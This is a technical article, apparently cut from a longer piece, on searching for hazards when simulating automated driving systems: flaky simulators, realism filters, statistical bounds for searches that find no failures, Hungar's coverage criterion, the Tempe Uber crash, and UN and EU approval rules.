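- The simulator may be wrong. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a test in which the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground.

### Why searches find so many of them

Optimisers search for high-scoring scenarios, and misleading ones often score highest. For example, a driver who reacts after one second and then brakes at 7 m/s² would still crash in about 10 per cent of the cut-in's scenario space if the other car changed lanes instantly and then held its speed. Random tests would fall in that region about one time in ten. An optimiser that minimises time to collision (TTC) concentrates its tests there, because the region contains the shortest gaps and the highest closing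 speeds.

Simulator errors build up in a similar way. Suppose each of 10,000 harmless scenarios has a one in a thousand chance per run of triggering a glitch that registers as a crash. Running each once would produce about ten false crashes, and an evolutionary search would then breed new scenarios from those ten. Learned adversaries have the same weakness. Humeniuk and colleagues warn that when a reward treats all collisions alike, the adversary learns unrealistic, overly aggressive manoeuvres.

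### Limits on motion and likelihood

The easiest filter rejects motions that no vehicle could make. A car that changes lanes smoothly over a width $W$ in time $T$ needs a peak sideways acceleration of $2\pi W/T^2$. With a 3.5 m lane and a 2-second lane change, that is 5.5 m/s², which is harsh but possible on dry asphalt. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the limit is about 2 m/s², so the lane change must last at least 3.3 seconds. A simulator that moves the other car along a scripted path will still carry out the 2-second lane change on ice.

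Possible motions can still be extremely unlikely, so some methods also limit how far each disturbance may depart from normal behaviour. The limit has to apply to the whole run, because a limit of 3 standard deviations on each step still lets an adversary go that far from the mean at every step. If the steps were independent, twenty such accelerations in a row would have a probability of about one in $10^{57}$.

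### Could anyone have avoided it?

Reachability analysis checks whether any manoeuvre would have prevented the crash. At each time step, a program computes every position and speed the ego vehicle could have reached by braking, accelerating and steering, and deletes those at which it would overlap another road user. If none are left at some step, the crash was unavoidable. Klischat and Althoff used the size of the area covered by the remaining positions as their danger score.

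This test is strict on the driving system because it uses every car's position three seconds later. It may count a crash as avoidable when the only escape was a gap that nobody could have predicted.

A more practical standard is to replay the scenario with a reference driver, a model of a competent driver, in place of the system. The tester counts the failure as a real hazard if the reference driver avoids the crash. The result depends on the model's settings. In the cut-in example, if the driver reacts after half a second instead of one, the share of the space where a crash is unavoidable falls from 10 to 6 per cent. Automated systems can react faster than people, so a crash that the reference driver cannot avoid may still be one that a good system should avoid.

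### Who caused it?

Humeniuk and colleagues built responsibility into Dynasto's definition of a valid crash. Their rules discard a collision if, at any time before it, the adversary did one of three things:

- cut in closer than a safe distance;
- braked in front of the ego vehicle when already closer than that distance;
- accelerated behind the ego vehicle in the same lane.

For two cars in the same lane that can both brake at rate $a$, the safe distance is

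$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_{\text{rear}}^2 - v_{\text{front}}^2}{2a} + v_{\text{rear}}\,\tau + d_{\min},$$

with $a = 5$ m/s², a reaction time $\tau$ of 0.2 seconds and a minimum distance $d_{\min}$ of 5 m. When the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and the other car cuts in at 25 m/s, this gives 27.5 + 6 + 5 = 38.5 m.

The rule is too lenient on the driving system. Suppose the other car cuts in 15 m ahead and then holds its speed, so the gap closes at 5 m/s. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s² needs only 10 m to avoid a crash. A system that failed to brake and hit that car would have a serious fault, but under the rule the other car is at fault and the crash is discarded. The formula requires 38.5 m because it allows for the front car braking to a stop, which did not happen here. The rules also cover the whole run, so if an adversary accelerates harmlessly behind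 the ego vehicle early on, a later crash with a different cause can be discarded.

### How extreme is a generated case?

Another way to judge a scenario is by how unusual it is for the traffic it came from. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How corner is a corner case?*, rank generated highway scenarios by percentile. Their model takes about one second of traffic from the highD recordings and predicts the distribution of the smallest post-encroachment time (PET) between the ego vehicle and its neighbours over the next seven seconds. Requesting the 90th percentile sets a target PET that only a tenth of natural continuations would match or fall below. A diffusion model then generates the vehicles' motion, and in the last steps the program measures the PET and adjusts the trajectories towards the target.

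Percentiles help because the same PET can be normal in one situation and unusual in another. The share of natural continuations with a PET of one second or less was 32 per cent with three to five vehicles in the scene and 61 per cent with nine or more. A one-second PET is therefore near the 68th percentile of severity in light traffic and the 39th in dense traffic.

The method met 1,422 of 1,440 requests to within five percentile points, while the other generators met 13 to 17 per cent. This shows precise control, but the same learned distribution is used to set the target and measure the result, so the test cannot detect errors in that distribution. The most extreme request was the 90th percentile, which one in ten natural continuations would reach. The crashes that testers look for are far rarer, and the 9,913 training clips contain only about ten cases beyond the 99.9th percentile.

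Liu and colleagues also replaced the ego vehicle with a rule-based planner and replayed the other cars without letting them react. At the 90th percentile, the planner collided in 14.6 per cent of 288 runs, compared with about 1 per cent of runs with recorded traffic. In each of these collisions, a car hit the planner from behind, and a real driver in that car would probably have braked. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the collisions as a measure of pressure from behind, not as planner failures.

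### When the same test gives different results

A simulator often fails to repeat a run exactly, even with a fixed random seed and a deterministic physics engine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names concurrency as one cause, since parts of a program that run at the same time can finish in a different order on different runs. A test that can pass on one run and fail on the next is called flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found about a third of CARLA driving scenarios potentially flaky.

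Amini and colleagues measured flakiness in five setups by running each random test ten times. Four setups had separate pass/fail rules for staying in lane, keeping clear of vehicles, keeping clear of fixed objects and reaching the destination, while the fifth checked only lane keeping.

| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Tests whose verdict changed, by rule |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in controller | 1,000 | 4 to 16% |
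| CARLA, Pylot (separate neural networks for separate tasks) | 1,000 | 0 to 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one network from sensors to control) | 100 | 0 to 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 23 to 74% |
| BeamNG, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

When Pylot was tested on keeping clear of vehicles, one run per test found 19 failures and ten runs per test found 66. Of those 66 tests, 64 were flaky, meaning they also passed at least once, and only two failed every time. A flaky test failed on roughly 27 per cent of its runs, so a single rerun would pass about three times in four. It takes ten reruns to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure again.

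Rerunning tests helps confirm failures but is a poor way to find them. Running each test ten times took 10,000 runs, and the same number of runs on different scenarios would have produced about 190 failures. To save effort, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run which tests are flaky. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 82 to 96 per cent in three setups.

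Other figures in the study need care. With BeamNG's built-in driver, the car came too close to another vehicle in at least one run of 744 tests, and it also passed each of those tests at least once. It failed 712 of them in a single run, so it failed them in nearly every run. If the runs were independent, it would be extremely unlikely for all 744 tests to pass at least once in ten runs, so something may have carried over from one run to the next. With CARLA's built-in controller, ten runs found 888 failures to keep clear of fixed objects and one run found 122. At least 766 tests would have to change verdict to explain the difference, but the study counts only 163, so the comparison for this setup is unreliable.

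Amini and colleagues also watched videos of 40 flaky tests. Only the one with the disappearing streets was physically impossible. In 11 others, vehicles became unstable, for instance by spinning on the spot. In the remaining 28, the runs differed in believable ways, such as a collision in some and a near miss in others. They recommend discarding only the impossible test. Keeping the 28 is sensible, but whether to keep the 11 is less clear, because a controller that receives its inputs at the wrong rate in a simulator may work properly in a vehicle.

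### Fast and detailed simulators

Running a scenario in a second simulator is another way to check it. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* prioritizes tests on which two simulators agree, which should be less flaky. Running two detailed simulators takes a lot of computation, so multi-fidelity testing combines a fast, simplified simulator with a slow, detailed one.

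*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of fast and detailed simulators on 592 scenarios. The fast simulators give the driving system perfect information about its surroundings and use a simple model of vehicle motion. The detailed ones, CARLA and BeamNG, have more realistic physics and took 1.8 to 4 times as long per test. The pass or fail results matched on 78.5 per cent of scenarios for the driving system Autoware Mini and 62.3 per cent for the motion planner FrenetiX. Most of these matches were passes, so they are weak evidence that the simulators agree on failures. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 per cent of scenarios, or about ten. When they disagreed, the fast simulator had usually missed a failure.

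SimFusion uses this pattern to choose a simulator for each test:

1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and record whether the verdicts match.
2. Train a classifier to predict the chance of a match from the scenario's parameters.
3. During an evolutionary search, use the fast simulator if that chance exceeds 0.8, and the detailed one otherwise.
4. Rerun any failure from the fast simulator in the detailed one.

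The table shows how many failures the detailed simulator confirmed per search, on average. All methods in a column had the same time limit.

| Method | Pedestrian crossing | Cut-in | Motorway lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast simulator only | 17 | 0 | 6 |
| Detailed simulator only | 76 | 129 | 16 |
| Detailed simulator with a surrogate model | 164 | 88 | 37 |
| SimFusion | 247 | 177 | 44 |

Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to the learned choice of simulator, but their control experiment suggests that this choice explains only part of it. SimFusion found 17 per cent more failures than a random choice of simulator for Autoware Mini and 22 per cent more for FrenetiX. By that measure, random choice would have found about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. The time saved cannot explain the gain either, since SimFusion ran slightly fewer tests on the cut-in scenario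 than the detailed simulator did alone.

Collecting the training data also takes time. For the pedestrian crossing, it raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds when spread over six searches. With a single search, the average would be about 152 seconds, compared with 142 for the detailed simulator alone. A new version of the driving system could also change where the simulators agree, and the classifier would then need new data.

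Step 4 catches the fast simulator's false alarms but not the failures that the fast simulator misses. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had been run only in the fast simulator and had passed, and reran them in the detailed one. There, 20 per cent failed for the pedestrian crossing and 16 per cent for the lane change.

### From the simulator to the road

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms, where the system fails only in simulation, from false confidence, where it fails only in reality. A tester can measure false alarms by repeating simulated failures on a test track, but has to repeat some of the simulated passes there to measure false confidence.

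Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, of which 107 compared sensor data or perception results. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate. More realistic images do not guarantee more reliable pass/fail results, and a small timing error can reverse a result when the car only just stops in time. Agreement between simulators does not prove a result correct, since both can share the same mistake. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that run each scenario both in simulation and physically and report all four combinations of pass and fail.

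Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a common industry procedure for assessing simulators. The standard qualifies virtual test environments on three levels: their performance, how their makers developed them, and how testers use them. According to the November 2026 article, it can support the evidence manufacturers submit under UN Regulation No. 185 but does not replace that regulation's requirements. The level of use matters most for a hazard search, because engineers tend to check a simulator against ordinary driving, where measurements are plentiful, while an optimiser tests it in emergencies, where they have few or none.

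### Real faults in unrealistic tests

An unrealistic scenario that all these filters would remove can still expose a real software fault. The Milan motion planner found no valid plan when a fast car started close behind a slow one. A well-driven car might never get into that position, but a planner without a fallback will also fail when a sensor detects the slow car late. Discarding the test because of its starting position would hide the fault.

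Unrealistic failures can help with debugging, but not all of them are worth fixing. If developers tuned the rule-based planner to avoid the replayed cars that hit it from behind, they could make it brake less, which would make it more dangerous in real traffic. Estimates of how often the system will crash should also exclude unrealistic failures.

Testers can often tell whether a failure is a real hazard by making the scenario more realistic one step at a time. If a system hits a car that cuts in within one second, the tester can lengthen the lane change to two seconds, then three, and run each version several times. If the failure persists, it is a hazard. If it disappears, engineers can still check the log for a software fault, such as a tracker that lost the car halfway through the lane change.

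## What a search that finds nothing proves

A tester simulates 10,000 concrete scenarios from a logical scenario with six parameters, and none of them fails. The conclusion that the driving system is safe in this logical scenario depends on four premises: the budget was large enough, the search skipped no region, the score registers every harm, and the parameters include whatever causes the harm. The simulator also has to be accurate, which no number of simulated runs can show. If someone is 90 per cent sure of each of the four premises, and their doubts are independent, they should be only 66 per cent sure that all four hold.

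### Clean random runs

If the runs were independent, uniform random draws, one calculation accounts for both the limited number of runs and the regions they missed. By the 3/p rule, 10,000 runs without a failure mean, with 95 per cent confidence, that failures fill less than 0.03 per cent of the space. In six dimensions, however, a box with 0.03 per cent of the volume can still span 26 per cent of every parameter's range.

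The probability that the scenario is free of failures also depends on what the tester believed beforehand, so the bound does not give it. Suppose the tester gave even odds to two possibilities, no failures at all or one failure region of a given size. After 10,000 clean runs, the probability that the region exists falls from 50 per cent to 0.005 per cent if the region fills 0.1 per cent of the space, but only to 47.5 per cent if it fills 0.001 per cent.

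Repairing and retesting also weakens the bound. Suppose developers test in batches of 3,000 random runs, attempt a repair after each batch that contains a failure, and stop at the first batch without one. If the repairs leave the failure rate at 0.1 per cent, each batch has a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of ten batches passes is 40 per cent. A safety argument that presents only the passing batch is therefore misleading.

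### Runs that a search has chosen

The 3/p rule assumes that every run has the same chance $p$ of hitting a failure, whatever the earlier results were. An adaptive search breaks this assumption, and its chance of hitting a failure depends on the shape of the score as well as on $p$.

Suppose a system fails when the gap to the car ahead is in the shortest tenth of its range, because its tracker loses cars that close. At longer gaps, the score gets slightly worse as the gap grows. A search for worse scores moves to long gaps and stays there, and it can make any number of runs without finding a failure. A hundred random runs would miss the failures only about three times in 100,000.

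In the Milan planner study, one Bayesian search took 472 runs to find a start from which the planner had no valid plan. Applying the 3/p rule to the 471 runs before it would put the share of such starts below 0.64 per cent, but they filled 3.6 per cent of the grid. Even if they filled only half that share of the volume, the bound would be too low by a factor of almost three.

Many searches also stop automatically, for example once the expected improvement is small everywhere. When this happens depends on the surrogate model's settings. In the cut-in example with two tested gaps, a length-scale of 5 m gives a 35 m gap a 16 per cent chance of being more dangerous than the worst run so far. A length-scale of 45 m makes that chance practically zero, so the search would not test there. Stopping after a fixed number of runs without improvement is no safer, because a search stuck in a harmless region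 does not improve either.

Mixing in random runs restores a valid bound. Suppose each run has a one in ten chance of being a uniform random draw, regardless of earlier results. If the failure share is $p$, each run then has at least a $p/10$ chance of hitting a failure, so the probability of $N$ clean runs is at most $(1-p/10)^N$. With 10,000 clean runs, the failure share is below 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, however the search chose the other runs.

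Testers can also measure how often a search misses faults by planting some in the driving system, as Birkemeyer and colleagues did with their cruise control. If the search exposes all of 50 planted faults, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 6 per cent of faults of that kind. Real faults may be harder to find, particularly those that have survived earlier testing.

### How far one safe run reaches

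To rule out failures completely, rather than limit their share, a tester has to assume something about the score between the tested points. The simplest assumption is the Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the score can change. With every parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a safe run at $x$ excludes failures at all points whose parameters each differ from those of $x$ by at most

$$r(x) = \frac{f(x)-\delta}{L},$$

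where $\delta$ is the failure threshold and $L$ the Lipschitz constant. Take the minimum time to collision (TTC) as the score, a threshold of 0.5 seconds and $L = 10$, so that moving every parameter by a tenth of its range changes the TTC by at most 1 second. The table gives the cost of clearing a six-parameter space if every run had the same score.

| Minimum TTC in each run | Distance cleared either way, as a share of each range | Runs for the whole space | Time at 12 seconds a run |
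|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 s | 25% | 64 | 13 minutes |
| 1.5 s | 10% | 15,625 | 52 hours |
| 0.75 s | 2.5% | 64 million | 24 years |

Borderline cases take up nearly all of the runs. If 1 per cent of the space had a time to collision of about 0.75 seconds, clearing that part alone would take 640,000 runs, or 89 days. A system with wide margins everywhere therefore takes relatively few runs to clear, and a report of a search that found no hazards should always include the worst score.

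This guarantee still holds under adaptive testing, because it depends only on where the runs were and their scores. A tester can simulate the centre of a cube, check whether the cleared distance reaches the cube's sides, and if not, split the cube into 64 smaller ones and repeat. The search can stop when every cube is cleared. If the budget runs out first, the tester has a list of the uncleared cubes.

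$L$ is hard to estimate because the steepest change between two runs shows only that $L$ is at least that large, and a steeper change may lie between points that nobody tested. In six dimensions, doubling $L$ multiplies the number of runs needed by 64. Minimum TTC also jumps to infinity when the closing speed reaches zero, so the tester has to cap it or use a different score. In a flaky scenario, where the same test can give different results, one safe run does not prove that the tested point is safe.

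### Hungar's coverage criterion

Hungar (2020), in *A Concept of Scenario Space Exploration with Criticality Coverage Guarantees*, proposes a criterion that can determine when to stop testing. A program simulates test cases from a finite number of logical scenarios and stops when the criterion holds. If some additional conditions also hold, the runs so far are enough to assert that the system is safe, even though they cover a tiny fraction of the possible cases. Hungar derives the criterion from assumptions about the system's inner workings and about how to express the safety of a traffic situation mathematically.

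As a made-up example, suppose that a planner can only brake or change lane, that the log records which it chose, and that the score satisfies the Lipschitz condition among all runs with the same manoeuvre. The score may still jump where the planner switches between the two. An untested point is cleared if it lies within the safe distance of both a braking run and a lane-change run, because the planner must choose one of those manoeuvres there.

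In one example, only the gap in a cut-in varies, from 5 to 60 m, with $L = 10$ and a threshold of 0.5 seconds as before. At a 12 m gap the planner brakes and the minimum TTC is 2.0 seconds, which shows that braking is safe for gaps up to 20 m. At 18 m it changes lane and the minimum TTC is 1.7 seconds, which shows that lane changes are safe for gaps down to 11.4 m. Every gap between 12 and 18 m is therefore safe whether the planner brakes or changes lane, even though the tester does not know where it switches. If the minimum TTC for the lane change had been 1.0 seconds, lane changes would have been shown to be safe only down to 15.25 m, and the search would have to continue.

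The list of manoeuvres has to be complete, which is hard to guarantee even for hand-written software. The Milan planner was designed to follow, stop or overtake, but it also stands still when its optimisation program finds no plan. A tester who listed only the three intended manoeuvres would have cleared points where this unintended fourth behaviour occurs.

Assumptions like these are much harder to justify for learned driving software. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands has no list of manoeuvres in its code. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on how strongly a network amplifies a change in its input by multiplying the limits of its layers, but the result is usually far too large to use. Ten layers that can each triple a difference give a limit of 59,049. With $L$ that large, a safe run with a margin of 2.5 seconds would prove safe only the scenarios within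 about 0.004 per cent of each parameter's range on either side. Feedback between the car and its surroundings raises the limit further, since a difference that can grow by 10 per cent at each step can grow almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

These limits are worst cases, and a network may behave much more smoothly in practice. But the assumption that it does rests on tests of the network, so the guarantee is no stronger than those tests. The approach looks more promising for a conventional planner that receives the positions of other cars directly. Hungar's later abstract, *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, adds the concept of an exploration procedure that reaches the required coverage. Hungar was still implementing and testing the procedure at the time.

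### Harms that the score does not register

A complete search with a poorly chosen score can still miss a whole type of accident. The TTC score in the *LAMBDA* car-following test does not account for collisions with the car behind. A crash can also involve only other vehicles. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for no reason, the driver behind may stop in time but be hit by a third car, and the ego vehicle can stay far from both throughout.

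Even a familiar score such as TTC can have two definitions. For crossing traffic, the European Union's approval rules divide the ego vehicle's distance to the other road user's line of movement by the ego vehicle's speed. In the earlier intersection example, the usual TTC was infinite, but the European formula gives 2 seconds for the car that was 20 m from the crossing point and travelling at 10 m/s. With a threshold of 2.5 seconds, the run would pass under the usual definition and fail under the European one.

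A tester can check a score by computing it for recorded crashes of many kinds, including those between other vehicles. If any crash scores as safe, the score has a gap. This check takes little effort, but it finds gaps only for kinds of crash that someone has already recorded.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's decisions in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

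The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 44 mph, the car was roughly 110 m away, and braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it within 28 m. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path and treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms.

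The Board named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and criticised Uber's safety procedures. But the software also failed, and a plausible logical scenario would not have included the conditions for that failure. A tester might have varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the crossing angle and the moment the pedestrian sets off, but only at a crosswalk. A simulator that gives the software each object's correct type would also have prevented the changes in how it classified the pedestrian. A search could have tested every point in that space and found the software safe.

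After the crash, it is easy to add the distance to the nearest crosswalk and a pushed bicycle to the search space. Before it, the tester has to choose from an endless list of such details, and existing rules may not help much. De Gelder and Op den Camp point out that UN Regulation No. 157 does not specify the parameters of its three example scenarios. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether the scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of the operational design domain (ODD). Such a check can reveal missing kinds of traffic, but a detail that the database does not record cannot show up as missing.

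### UN Regulation No. 185

The UN vehicle forum's vote in June 2026 did not complete the adoption of its regulation for driverless systems. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries party to the underlying agreement on 30 July. The regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, and it would enter into force on adoption, around the end of January 2027.

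The regulation does not set a test that every system must pass. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that regulators will audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to ensure that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions.

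Paragraph 7.3.2.14 is the closest to hazard search. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises it as requiring manufacturers to describe how they select scenarios to cover the reasonably foreseeable situations the system will encounter. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* reports that the description must also include the use of appropriate techniques to explore the parameter space. It also reports that a later paragraph requires manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage".

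Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, calls reasonable coverage a pass/fail criterion. The wording it quotes is weaker, because it contains no number and lets the manufacturer choose both the measure and the target. A manufacturer could meet the quoted requirement with a bound from random runs, a covering array or a Bayesian search, although these support very different conclusions. The quoted passages do not require a manufacturer to prove that a scenario space is free of failures.

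GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal that lists four measures assessors can use to judge coverage: the operational environment, the system's behavioural competencies, the types of scenario and compliance with the rules of the road. According to the proposal, none of them can document coverage robustly by itself. All four concern the variety of situations, so a manufacturer that tested one concrete cut-in, one crossing pedestrian and so on could do well on them while leaving the parameter space inside each logical scenario almost untested.

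Assessors can also run their own tests. Another Commission proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let them choose scenarios based on the system's description, its safety concept and the claims in its safety case, and run them in simulation. They could then use the random bound. An assessor could draw 300 concrete scenarios at random from one of the manufacturer's logical scenarios and run them in an hour, at 12 seconds each. If all of them passed, the failure share would be below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and the manufacturer would have had no influence on which points the assessor tested.

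According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's summary of feedback from governments and industry records a common view that the regulation generally applies to end-to-end systems, in which one network handles everything from sensors to control, and that these systems need no special treatment. Applying the same rules is workable for a safety case built on random tests and monitoring, which treat the software as a black box, but would not work for a guarantee that depends on the software's inner workings. The same feedback covered unknown scenarios and explainability, and the next step may lead to amendments. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum's working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029.

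### The European Union's rules

The European Union's approval rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), require manufacturers to document that their system is free of unreasonable risk in relevant scenarios, and set the parameters for those scenarios. This makes different manufacturers' results easier to compare, but if the regulation omits a parameter, every manufacturer who relies on it will overlook that parameter. The UN approach leaves more of the choice to each manufacturer, who knows the system best but also has an interest in passing.

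The European definition of unreasonable risk compares the overall level of risk with that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. It therefore concerns the probability of failure, which a search that finds no failures does not estimate. The regulation also defines critical scenarios broadly enough to include heavy rain, low sun that dazzles a camera, and edge cases with an exceptionally low probability, all of which a tester can easily leave out of a logical scenario.

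In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added a list of basic test scenarios for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It also set out to end the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for such cars. The parking system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, but the approval authority checks this with a finite list of scenarios. One test puts an object in the car's way in up to eight kinds of place, such as behind a curve or near the top of a ramp. The authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can request more scenarios.

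The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" for this test, which the rules define as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a system cannot detect a crouching toddler, the toddler is not a relevant object, and the standard test will not reveal the problem unless the authority asks for more. The system's own ability therefore sets the lower end of the range of road user sizes in the standard test.

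Finite lists are controversial more generally because they could contradict the goal of covering as many scenarios as possible, as DGITM (2025), a directorate of the French transport ministry, notes. In its working principles, DGITM therefore keeps such a list at the level of functional scenarios, which are broad enough to help cover the space, and considers more than collisions between two vehicles. A short list of concrete tests is easier to defend in a car park, where the maximum speed is 30 km/h and a car braking at 5 m/s² stops within 7 m. At 130 km/h, the same braking takes 130 m, and many more details of the traffic can affect the outcome.
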